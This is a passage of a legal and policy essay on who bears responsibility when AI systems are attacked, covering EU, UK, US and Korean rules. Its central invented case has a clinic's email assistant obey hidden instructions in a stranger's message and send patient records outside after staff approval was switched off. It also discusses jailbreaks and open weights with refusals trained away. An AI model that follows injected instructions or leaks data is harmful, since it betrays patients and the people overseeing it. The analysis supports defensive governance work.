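The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same email assistant. Each clinic could prevent a certain attack by checking outgoing messages, which would cost it $2,000 a year. The assistant's maker could prevent the attack everywhere with a software rule that costs $300,000 a year to maintain. Under this principle, the maker should provide the rule, because it costs only $300 per clinic. With 100 clinics, the checks would cost $200,000 in total, less than the rule, so the clinics should do them.

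Calabresi's principle can also make the victim responsible. A patient might be able to prevent a leak more easily than anyone else, by not telling the doctor something, but it would be unfair to make that the patient's job.

Another principle assigns the duty to whoever knows of the weakness. It must be paired with the duty to test, or a company could avoid responsibility by not looking for weaknesses. Knowledge also does not pass easily between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact.

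Profit is a poor guide to which organisation can prevent an attack, although it can seem right that those who profit from a risk should pay for the harm. A reseller may earn a large margin on a model it can't change. If responsibility followed profit alone, a developer that loses money on every customer would owe nothing.

Under a fourth principle, whoever controls the system when the attack happens is responsible, as drivers usually are for their cars. Taken alone, this favours companies that sell something dangerous and end their involvement before anyone uses it. Under a fifth, whoever made the risky design choice is responsible, but a dangerous product may result from a dozen choices that each seemed harmless.

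Responsibility for harm involving a self-driving car can fall on very different parties, depending on how it is assigned. Suppose the carmaker bought its image classifier from a supplier whose engineers know that certain stickers on road signs fool it. The supplier knows about the weakness, the carmaker makes the profit and chose to rely on the classifier, the owner has some control on the road, and the city might be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost by cleaning its signs.

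*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. When these factors point to different parties, it is reasonable to use them for different questions. The power to prevent harm at reasonable cost matters most in deciding who should take a precaution, and knowledge creates a duty to warn those who have that power. Blame depends more on what each party chose and what it knew or should have known. Profit matters mainly in deciding who should bear a loss when nobody was at fault.

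### The clinic's email assistant

In an invented case, a small clinic uses an assistant that answers email and arranges referrals. An integrator, a company that assembles products from other companies' parts, built it on a developer's model and gave it access to the clinic's inbox and patient records. At first, a staff member had to approve every message that contained records, which took about 13 minutes a day (80 messages at ten seconds each). The practice manager turned this step off on a settings page that described the change only as "faster sending". A stranger then sent a message that looked like a referral but contained hidden instructions, and the assistant emailed a patient's records to an outside address.

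| Principle | Whom it mainly points to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Integrator | One rule could stop every clinic's assistant from sending records to unknown addresses |
| Knowledge | Developer and integrator | The developer had measured how often such attacks succeed, and the integrator knew what they could reach |
| Profit | All three | The two companies earn fees and the clinic saves staff time |
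| Control at the time | Clinic | It ran the assistant and chose its settings |
| Risky design | Integrator | It combined patient records, strangers' email and the power to send, then made approval optional |

**The developer** owed the integrator a model trained to resist hostile instructions, honest results from adaptive tests, and a clear statement of what the model could not safely do alone. It didn't have to know how each clinic had set up its assistant. If it did all this, it isn't to blame, but it should still help explain the attack and improve the model. If it advertised the model as safe for unsupervised work with medical records, it shares the blame even though it never saw the clinic's settings.

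**The integrator** owed the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that models should become more robust, but that applications must still limit what a model may do, check its outputs and monitor its behaviour. The integrator let the clinic switch off the most important limit, and the clinic's decision to do so doesn't excuse the integrator. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. Such a mistake was probable when the clinic had to handle 80 approvals a day. The integrator should therefore have required approval only for unfamiliar addresses and explained the danger on the settings page.

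Suppose the developer had also offered an optional defence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes one that a developer supplies and an integrator can switch on by placing a few specially trained tokens before the model's input. The paper leaves the choice to the integrator because defences can make a model less useful. If the integrator had left such a defence off in a product that handles medical records, it would need a very good reason.

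The clinic owed its patients confidentiality, and it should have asked what the approval step was for before removing it. It didn't owe them an expert inspection of the model. Participants in an industry meeting on software security, *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), said that organisations found it hard to choose outside models they could trust, and a small clinic is unlikely to do better. The clinic is to blame for carelessly removing the step, but less so because the settings page was misleading. Blaming the manager alone would be unfair if the clinic's owners had demanded faster replies without allowing time for checks.

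*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control. On this view, the integrator can't hold the clinic responsible for such layers just because its contract names the clinic as the system's owner.

Blame can't be divided simply by calculating how much difference each failure made. Suppose staff approval would have stopped 80% of such leaks, and a rule against unknown addresses would have stopped 90%. The integrator can truthfully say that the clinic's safeguard would probably have protected the patient, and the clinic can say the same of the integrator's missing rule. The two figures add up to 170%, so they can't be shares of the blame. Each party had a good chance to prevent the leak and missed it. This is a case of fragmented responsibility, in which the integrator is responsible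 for the design and the clinic for the setting.

Working this out requires records of what the assistant read and did. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains that investigators struggle because an agent's reasoning is opaque, its actions may run through several companies' tools, and logs often have gaps. But it adds that software can record its own actions in a form others can verify, which could make an agent easier to audit than the process it replaces. The integrator owed the clinic such a log, because nobody else could have built it into the product.

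Cooper and colleagues argue that accountability requires deciding who is answerable to whom, for what and under which circumstances. The patient's relationship is with the clinic, so the clinic should explain what happened and handle the complaint, even though the integrator is more to blame. Otherwise the patient would have to trace the supply chain to get an answer. The companies can argue afterwards about how to divide the liability, and under joint and several liability a court may let the patient collect the whole loss from one of them.

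### Shared responsibility in the cloud and in AI

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage, faced a similar problem years earlier. Amazon's shared responsibility model makes the company responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, machines and basic software. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, including their data, passwords and permissions. The exact division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare machine has to update its operating system, while one who buys a ready-made storage service doesn't.

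Microsoft's shared responsibility framework for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built around it, and the way people use it. A customer that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the platform and application security to Microsoft, but still has to manage staff accounts, control access to data and train its staff. A customer that builds an application on a hosted model takes on more of the application security, and a customer that runs its own model also takes on most of the platform security.

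A scheme like this makes a gap in responsibility less likely, because each company can see its duties before anything goes wrong. It is less helpful in the clinic's case, because the approval step was part of the application but switching it off was a decision about use. The integrator and the clinic could each say that the decision belonged to the other's layer. A hostile email also crosses all three layers, because it arrives through ordinary use, the application passes it on, and the model follows it. Someone therefore has to be responsible for how the layers work together, and the integrator is best placed to do this because it chose the combination.

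Developers can also say responsibility is shared when they have in fact left customers to protect themselves. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts the cloud schemes with what many AI developers do, which is to rely for security on vague instructions to the model or on users who can't fully assess the risk. The paper notes that typical developers also lack the necessary expertise, and recommends giving them ready-made protections such as sandboxes, closed environments that limit the damage a program can do.

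The history of cloud storage supports this worry. Customers repeatedly exposed private files by setting their storage to public. Under Amazon's scheme this was the customer's mistake, but the clear division of duties didn't stop the leaks. In April 2023 Amazon began blocking public access to new storage by default, so customers who wanted it had to change the setting deliberately.

The objection therefore doesn't defeat every such scheme, but it limits what a fair one can require. A party given a duty needs the power to carry it out, enough information to understand it, and the means to pay for it. A clinic, for example, can remove a former employee's account, but it can't judge whether a filter catches hidden text. The safe setting should be the default. A contract between the companies can't reduce what they owe the patient, who never signed it.

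Moving every duty away from users could leave them worse off, because users who are told that the company protects them may take fewer precautions even if the company does little. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) studied people who used general chatbots for help with their mental health. Those who considered privacy their own responsibility took more precautions, such as withholding details, than those who left it to someone else. But withholding details may also mean getting worse help, so users' caution is a poor substitute for a secure product.

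### What companies and experts say

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many security analysts assumed that widely used software from companies such as Google and Facebook was already secure against attack. Organisations also seemed to shift responsibility to their suppliers. One that rented machine learning as a service said it expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms".

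The paper illustrates this attitude with a single quotation and gives no count, so the interviews don't show how common it was. Microsoft is also one of these suppliers. Still, a customer that expects its supplier to handle security may neglect the work that only the customer can do.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, found the opposite tendency among six people who worked on AI at five companies. The six had taken some steps to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users, such as doctors who were supposed to judge the system's advice for themselves. Some also thought that users had little need to know how the systems worked. These positions are hard to reconcile, because users can't judge a system's advice well if nobody has explained the system to them.

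Both studies are old, and newer evidence from inside companies is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to settle much, but if the pattern is real, the engineers who build a model may not be the most alert to its weaknesses.

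*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, surveyed outside experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Members rated 24 kinds of AI risk on scales from 1 to 5, answering only where they had relevant knowledge. One of the 24 was attacks on AI systems, a field in which 103 members reported expertise.

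The panel's median responsibility rating for general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5 across nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The panel rated users and other affected people 4 or 5 for vulnerability but gave them at most moderate responsibility. Companies that supply computing power or data scored low on both vulnerability and responsibility. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers are the most exposed but engineers and regulators have the main duty to prevent crashes.

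Some experts disagreed. One called it "wrong-headed" to make model developers primarily responsible for security weaknesses. This expert argued that the weakness lies in the whole system, not the model, that nobody should expect a system to secure itself, and that the deployer has to manage the risk. Another, writing about privacy, held deployers most responsible because they choose the suppliers, decide what data to keep and deal directly with users.

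The security expert's objection counts a developer that offers its own model as an online service as a deployer too, so OpenAI would still be responsible for ChatGPT. The objection is persuasive for the clinic, where the most effective safeguard was a limit on what the assistant could send. It is less persuasive for a jailbreak, which can work through the model's answers alone, or for a weakness that affects hundreds of products at once. If only the developer can retrain the model, leaving every deployer to work around the same flaw wastes effort, and at least one of them will probably fail.

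The Delphi study can't settle this dispute. Its panel gave a single rating of responsibility that combined who is able to act, who ought to act and whose failure would cause the harm, although these can be different parties. Only 9 of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies, the group the panel considered most responsible, while 102 worked at universities. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so further data wouldn't resolve it. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none ends up holding it. They recommend leaving the main responsibility with developers and governance bodies, and treating everyone else's precautions as extra layers of protection.

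### When the model's weights are public

Open-weight models are the hardest case for these principles. Once the weights are public, the developer has little control over the copies and may earn nothing from them. Both are reasons to hold it less responsible, but it still chose to release the model and probably knows more about the model's weaknesses than anyone else.

Suppose the clinic's integrator had downloaded an open model and run it on its own servers. The integrator could then filter the inputs, keep logs, and retrain or replace the model, so it would take over most of the duties a developer has when it hosts a model. In principle, the patient would be no worse protected if the integrator had the necessary skill. The developer would still owe the integrator honest test results and a warning about known weaknesses, and should offer any filters it had built for the model. An integrator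 that can't carry out the duties it takes over should use a hosted model instead.

The position is very different when the attacker runs the model. A criminal who downloads the weights and trains away the refusals doesn't need an integrator or a deployer, so no other company can intervene. Saeri and colleagues argue that for some severe risks, deployers or users would act too late or on too small a scale, and in this case there may be no deployer to act. Unless the developer is accountable for its decision to release the model, only the criminal is accountable for the harm.

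Often someone else has already removed the model's refusals and published the altered version. That person has become a developer and has the same obligations as other developers, much as the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. But that person may be anonymous and impossible to hold responsible. The original developer can expect such versions to appear, so before release it should test what its model can do without refusals, as well as how well the refusals work.

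A developer can also offer a new model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. It then learns how people attack the model while it can still repair it, and can keep the weights private if the attacks reveal a serious danger. But people with good reasons to want the weights, including clinics, have to wait. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an outside company, which removes one way for the records to leak. For a small model that sorts referrals, this benefit probably outweighs the danger of misuse. For a model that could help someone cause mass harm, the developer should keep the weights private, and clinics will have to use a less capable model or a hosted one.

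## What codes, standards and regulation require

The patient whose records the clinic's AI assistant leaked had no contract with the companies that built it. Professional bodies, standards organisations and legislatures also make rules that don't depend on what the companies agreed among themselves. How well such a rule protects the patient depends on whom it binds, what it requires them to do, to whom they owe that duty and who can enforce it.

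### Security in the ethics codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Its seven general principles include avoiding harm, respecting privacy and honouring confidentiality. Security is instead covered by a professional duty to build systems that are "robustly and usably secure". Under this duty, members should guard against deliberate misuse, keep monitoring and patching a system after release, and make sure people affected by a data breach hear about it promptly. If misuse is predictable, the best choice may be not to build the system.

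The duties in the ACM code are close to a developer's moral duties, but the code binds individual members and not their employers. The ACM can expel a member who breaks it, but that doesn't help the person whose data leaked.

The European Commission's expert group on AI published non-binding ethics guidelines in 2019, based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group treats resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, which it links to the prevention of harm. It also recommends accessible ways to obtain redress. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which 193 countries adopted, is also non-binding. Unusually, it makes "safety and security" a principle, and it recommends that governments investigate and redress harm from AI.

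Treating security as a way to prevent harm has the advantage of giving developers no reason to harden cameras that a state uses to punish peaceful protest. A principle that valued security for its own sake might give them one.

### Standards that give each organisation its tasks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible, works out how a system could cause harm, tests it and deals with the risks. The framework lists adversarial examples and the theft of models or training data among its security concerns, and it recommends telling affected communities about incidents. But each organisation decides who does what, so a developer and a deployer could both follow the framework while each expects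 the other to limit what an assistant can send.

The UK government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI handles this problem better. Each of its 13 principles lists the roles it mainly applies to. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator puts it to use, and a data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data. One organisation can have several roles.

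| Subject | Developer's task | System operator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test a model or system before releasing it | Test the system before using it, with the developer's help |
| Threats the developer can't resolve | Tell the system operator | Tell end-users |
| Security updates | Supply them where possible | Pass them on to end-users |
| Help after an attack | Help end-users and others affected | Help end-users and others affected |

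Developers should also check that nobody can use a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data or non-public parts. System operators have to log what the system and its users do. In the clinic's case, the integrator would count as a developer because it adapted the model into a product, and the clinic would be the system operator. A small clinic would need the integrator's help to do the required testing and logging.

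The European standards body ETSI turned the UK code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A hospital can require a supplier to meet the standard by writing it into their contract, but otherwise the code and the standard are voluntary. The code recognises "affected entities", who may never use the system, but it suggests agreeing the process for helping people in contracts with end-users, and a bystander has no such contract.

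### Which systems must resist attack under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, places most duties on the "provider", broadly the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An integrator can therefore be a provider.

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoning and "confidentiality attacks", a phrase that seems to cover extraction of training data. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider doesn't have to achieve complete protection. Another article requires the instructions for use to state the expected robustness and cybersecurity, but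 these instructions go to the deployer, not the people the system affects.

The EU AI Act leaves the appropriate level of resilience to later standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both, and difficulties in applying them, in light of machine-learning research. A standard that accepted fixed tests, for example, would protect people much less than one that required adaptive tests.

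Article 15 also leaves out many of the systems in which attacks hurt people.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that match a crowd against a police list | Yes, where the law allows their use | The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk |
| A check that an applicant matches the photograph on their licence | Generally no | The Act's list excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
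| An image classifier in a medical device | Usually | The device needs an outside safety assessment |
| An image classifier in a self-driving car | Not directly | Separate vehicle approval rules apply |
| An assistant that answers office email | Generally no | Office email is not a listed high-risk use |

For face recognition, Article 15 of the Act nearly reverses the moral argument, which favours robust identity checks over robust crowd surveillance. The Act's ban on most live police use of face recognition in public places partly meets this objection. But where that use is legal, Article 15 requires the cameras to resist a protester's disguise, while it sets no matching duty for identity checks.

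### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 15 and 25, for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 15 and 25, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
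| Article 55, for the most capable general models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems without safeguards against making certain sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply generally don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The deciding date is when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a company could launch a diagnostic device in July 2028 and keep selling new units of the same design for years without meeting Article 15.

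This exemption is poorly suited to attacks, because an unchanged system can become easier to attack as methods improve. It could also discourage repairs, because a company might worry that regulators will treat retraining a vulnerable classifier as a significant change and apply all the high-risk rules to the device. Regulators could remove much of that worry by stating that ordinary security repairs don't count as significant changes.

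### What suppliers must tell each other

Article 25 sets out who counts as the provider when several companies are involved with a system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the clinic used its email assistant to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, it could become a provider, with duties it probably could not carry out.

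The original provider then loses that status but has to help its successor. Under the amended text of *Article 25*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, this includes supplying documentation, giving access for testing and informing the new provider of "known limitations and failure modes". A known susceptibility to prompt injection seems to qualify. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That is reasonable if the provider really discourages such use, but much less so if its sales staff promote the system to hospitals.

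Companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher.

These rules address the problem of companies withholding what they know, but they fit some supply chains badly. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles allow for. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes separate categories for model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. That would help describe the clinic's case, where the integrator made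 the most important choices. But the information still goes only to other companies, and Article 25 gives the patient no right to see it.

### The most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, widespread harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the model's provider must test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

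The required attack tests concern systemic risks. A hostile email that hijacks agents in thousands of companies might be a systemic risk, but the theft of one inbox is unlikely to be.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and attempts to train the safeguards away. The robustness required depends partly on how the provider releases the model, so publishing the weights should require more caution.

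The code also requires signatories to protect their models from theft. At a minimum, they have to consider insiders and outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt if a more capable model's weights are public, which matches the argument that copying a model adds little danger when a better one is already available. It is less clear whether the code covers distillation. It mentions "model theft" without defining it, and its definition of exfiltration concerns access to the weights, which a distiller doesn't need.

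Commitment 8 of the code concerns responsibility inside the company. It requires signatories to assign four jobs:

- **Oversight** of how the company manages systemic risk, for example by a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of the risks and of the response to serious incidents, for example by the head of research or product.
- **Support and monitoring**, including risk assessments, for example by a chief risk officer.
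- **Assurance** to the board or another independent body that the system works, for example by the head of internal audit.

This resembles Thompson's proposal to appoint overseers. The code's suggested arrangement eases the conflict between knowledge and independence by dividing the work. The head of research understands the model and manages its risks, while the executive who monitors those risks must not also run research or product development. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

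The arrangement makes it harder for an executive to say that security was someone else's job. However, the monitoring executive and the head of research may report to the same chief executive, who may want an early release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs, because this part of Commitment 8 most needed clarification. The jobs cover only systemic risks, so a company could follow the checklist and still have nobody responsible for small leaks of personal data.

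### The ban that covers circumvention

The 2026 amendments added a rule that comes much closer to a duty to prevent jailbreaks. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

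The European Parliament and Council explain that providers must consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards and correct misuse that people observe or report. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output they are meant to block or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. One successful jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that a provider breached these requirements, though it might be a breach if the provider ignored a jailbreak that was widely shared.

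The rule closely follows the moral argument because it depends on foreseeability and reasonable precautions, and doesn't excuse the provider merely because a user chose to misuse the system. It also protects people who never used the system, such as a woman whose neighbour makes fake nude pictures of her. The Act has no similar rule for jailbreaks that help someone commit fraud. This narrow scope may be justified, because such images are easier to define than fraudulent text and hardly ever have a legitimate use without the person's consent.

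### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act*, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to take care that components from other companies don't weaken their product. A manufacturer that finds a weakness in a component must report it to the component's maker and share any software fix it has developed. Piao and colleagues recommend a similar forwarding of reports. Manufacturers must also normally repair weaknesses for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter, and provide a contact point that isn't only automated. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

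The reporting duties already apply, having taken effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited weakness must:

1. Send an early warning to the responsible national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours.
2. Send a fuller notification within 72 hours.
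3. Send a final report within 14 days after a repair or other remedy is available.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with the final report due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may inform them instead.

Whether the Act applies to an AI service depends on how people use it. An assistant installed as an app is a software product. A model on the manufacturer's own servers counts as part of the product if the app can't perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot available only through a website is harder to bring under the Act, which regulates products and the remote processing that supports them, not online services on their own. If an app relies on another company's hosted model, whether the Act covers that model depends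 largely on whether it runs under the app maker's responsibility. The Act doesn't apply to medical devices or vehicles covered by certain other EU laws, so it generally doesn't cover the altered road sign case.

The Act doesn't mention jailbreaks. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an actively exploited vulnerability as one that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used "without permission of the system owner". Prompt injection through a stranger's email easily meets the second definition once a criminal has used it. EchoLeak would not have required a report of an actively exploited vulnerability, because Microsoft knew of no attacks.

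A jailbreak is harder to classify because the attacker is usually working in their own account. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer owns the system and hasn't given permission, but an attacker who runs the model on their own computer owns the system, so the definition doesn't seem to fit. The classification also depends on the result. A jailbreak that exposes another customer's data is clearly a security failure, but one that produces instructions for fraud leaves all data and functions intact except the refusal, so a developer could argue that it is a content failure rather than a cybersecurity failure. However, cyber threats under EU law include actions that could harm "other persons" as well as users. On balance, the definition covers a jailbreak of a hosted model that exposes data or takes control of a tool, but the case for covering one that only produces forbidden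 text is much weaker.

### The United States and South Korea

One of the most useful US federal rules is much older than modern AI. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair business practices, which are those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test combines two parts of the moral argument, the victim's inability to prevent the harm and the weighing of harm against benefits.

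The FTC has used this power against companies with poor security. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), criminals had broken into a hotel company's computers three times and taken payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. A federal appeals court let the FTC's case proceed, holding that a company doesn't generally escape responsibility for foreseeable harm just because someone else was the more immediate cause. The same reasoning could apply when an AI assistant leaks files in response to a hostile email. But the FTC chooses which cases to bring, and individuals can't sue under this law.

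California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code requires developers to report weight theft within five days even if nobody has been hurt, which leaves more time to warn people before a criminal uses the stolen model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU code and the California law, so one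 document may meet many of the requirements of both.

New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 bans some intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm, but protects a company from liability if another person used its system for the banned purpose. Unlike the new EU ban, the Texas law gives developers little reason to make jailbreaks harder.

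South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or lending, must manage risks, protect users and keep a person in charge. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) is unlikely to change a large company's decisions. Unusually, the Act defines affected people separately from users, and under the Act they should be able to receive a meaningful explanation of an AI system's results. That could help someone challenge a lending decision, but the Act doesn't guarantee them an account of an attack.

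### What an affected person can demand

Most of these rules require a company to report to an authority or another company, even when their purpose is to protect the public.

| Rule | What triggers it | First report | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited weakness or severe incident | 24 hours | Authorities, then affected users |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
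| EU code of practice | A death involving the model | 10 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Usually 15 days | State authorities |

Reports under the EU code must identify the victims or affected group and describe any safeguards that attackers got around. The code doesn't require signatories to send this information to the victims, though it would be valuable to them. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring notice to users, but people whose messages were in a user's inbox may not be users themselves.

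Data protection law fills part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides how to use personal data must protect it and normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell those people directly, whether or not they are customers. In the clinic's case, this means telling the patient. A public announcement can be enough when contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, so someone whose address an attacker extracted from a model may miss the news. Data protection law also doesn't help a pedestrian injured by a car that misread a sign.

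A rule can protect people without giving them a right to sue. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from brake inspections but have no claim against the inspector. An authority can inspect a model that an injured person could never afford to examine, and it can order changes that protect thousands of people when a lawsuit would help only one. These are good reasons to give authorities the main role in prevention.

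An authority may lack staff or never hear about an attack. Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority that supervises it, but a complaint doesn't guarantee an investigation. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will also receive these providers' reports of serious incidents and that it gained clearer powers of inspection. These changes should help it notice when the same weakness appears in several products. When the office fines such a provider, the money goes to the EU's general budget, so the victim has to seek compensation under other laws, such as the GDPR or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

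## Who pays after an attack

Victims can sue the attacker, but often nobody knows who the attacker is, and an attacker who has spent the stolen money can't repay it. Whether the developer or another company has to pay depends on the kind of harm, the type of claim and the country.

### Negligence, strict liability and contract

Suppose a self-driving car misreads an altered road sign and hits a pedestrian. To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian has to prove that the carmaker owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. The carmaker can argue that it took reasonable precautions, which a court might judge by the Hand test. It can also blame the person who altered the sign, but this defense is weaker the more foreseeable the attack was.

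Under strict product liability, the pedestrian has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The attacker still matters, because a successful attack doesn't by itself make a product defective, any more than a front door is defective because someone can break it down with an axe.

A contract claim depends on what the parties promised each other, so the car's owner may have one but the pedestrian doesn't. A contract can also settle in advance who bears the loss from an attack, usually in favour of whoever wrote it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report, the bank JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses from an AI agent.

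### Defective software in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but a software update that changes a product substantially can legally make it a new product. If a company updates an existing assistant in 2027 so that it can make payments, the new directive may therefore apply to it.

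Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover dangerous advice in an e-book. A developer might argue that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for making a weapon are also information. The victim's best answer is that the program that produced them is defective, but courts have not yet decided this.

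Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55, in the directive's preamble, gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The pedestrian could therefore recover the whole loss from the carmaker even though a stranger altered the sign. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the claim, for instance if they carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

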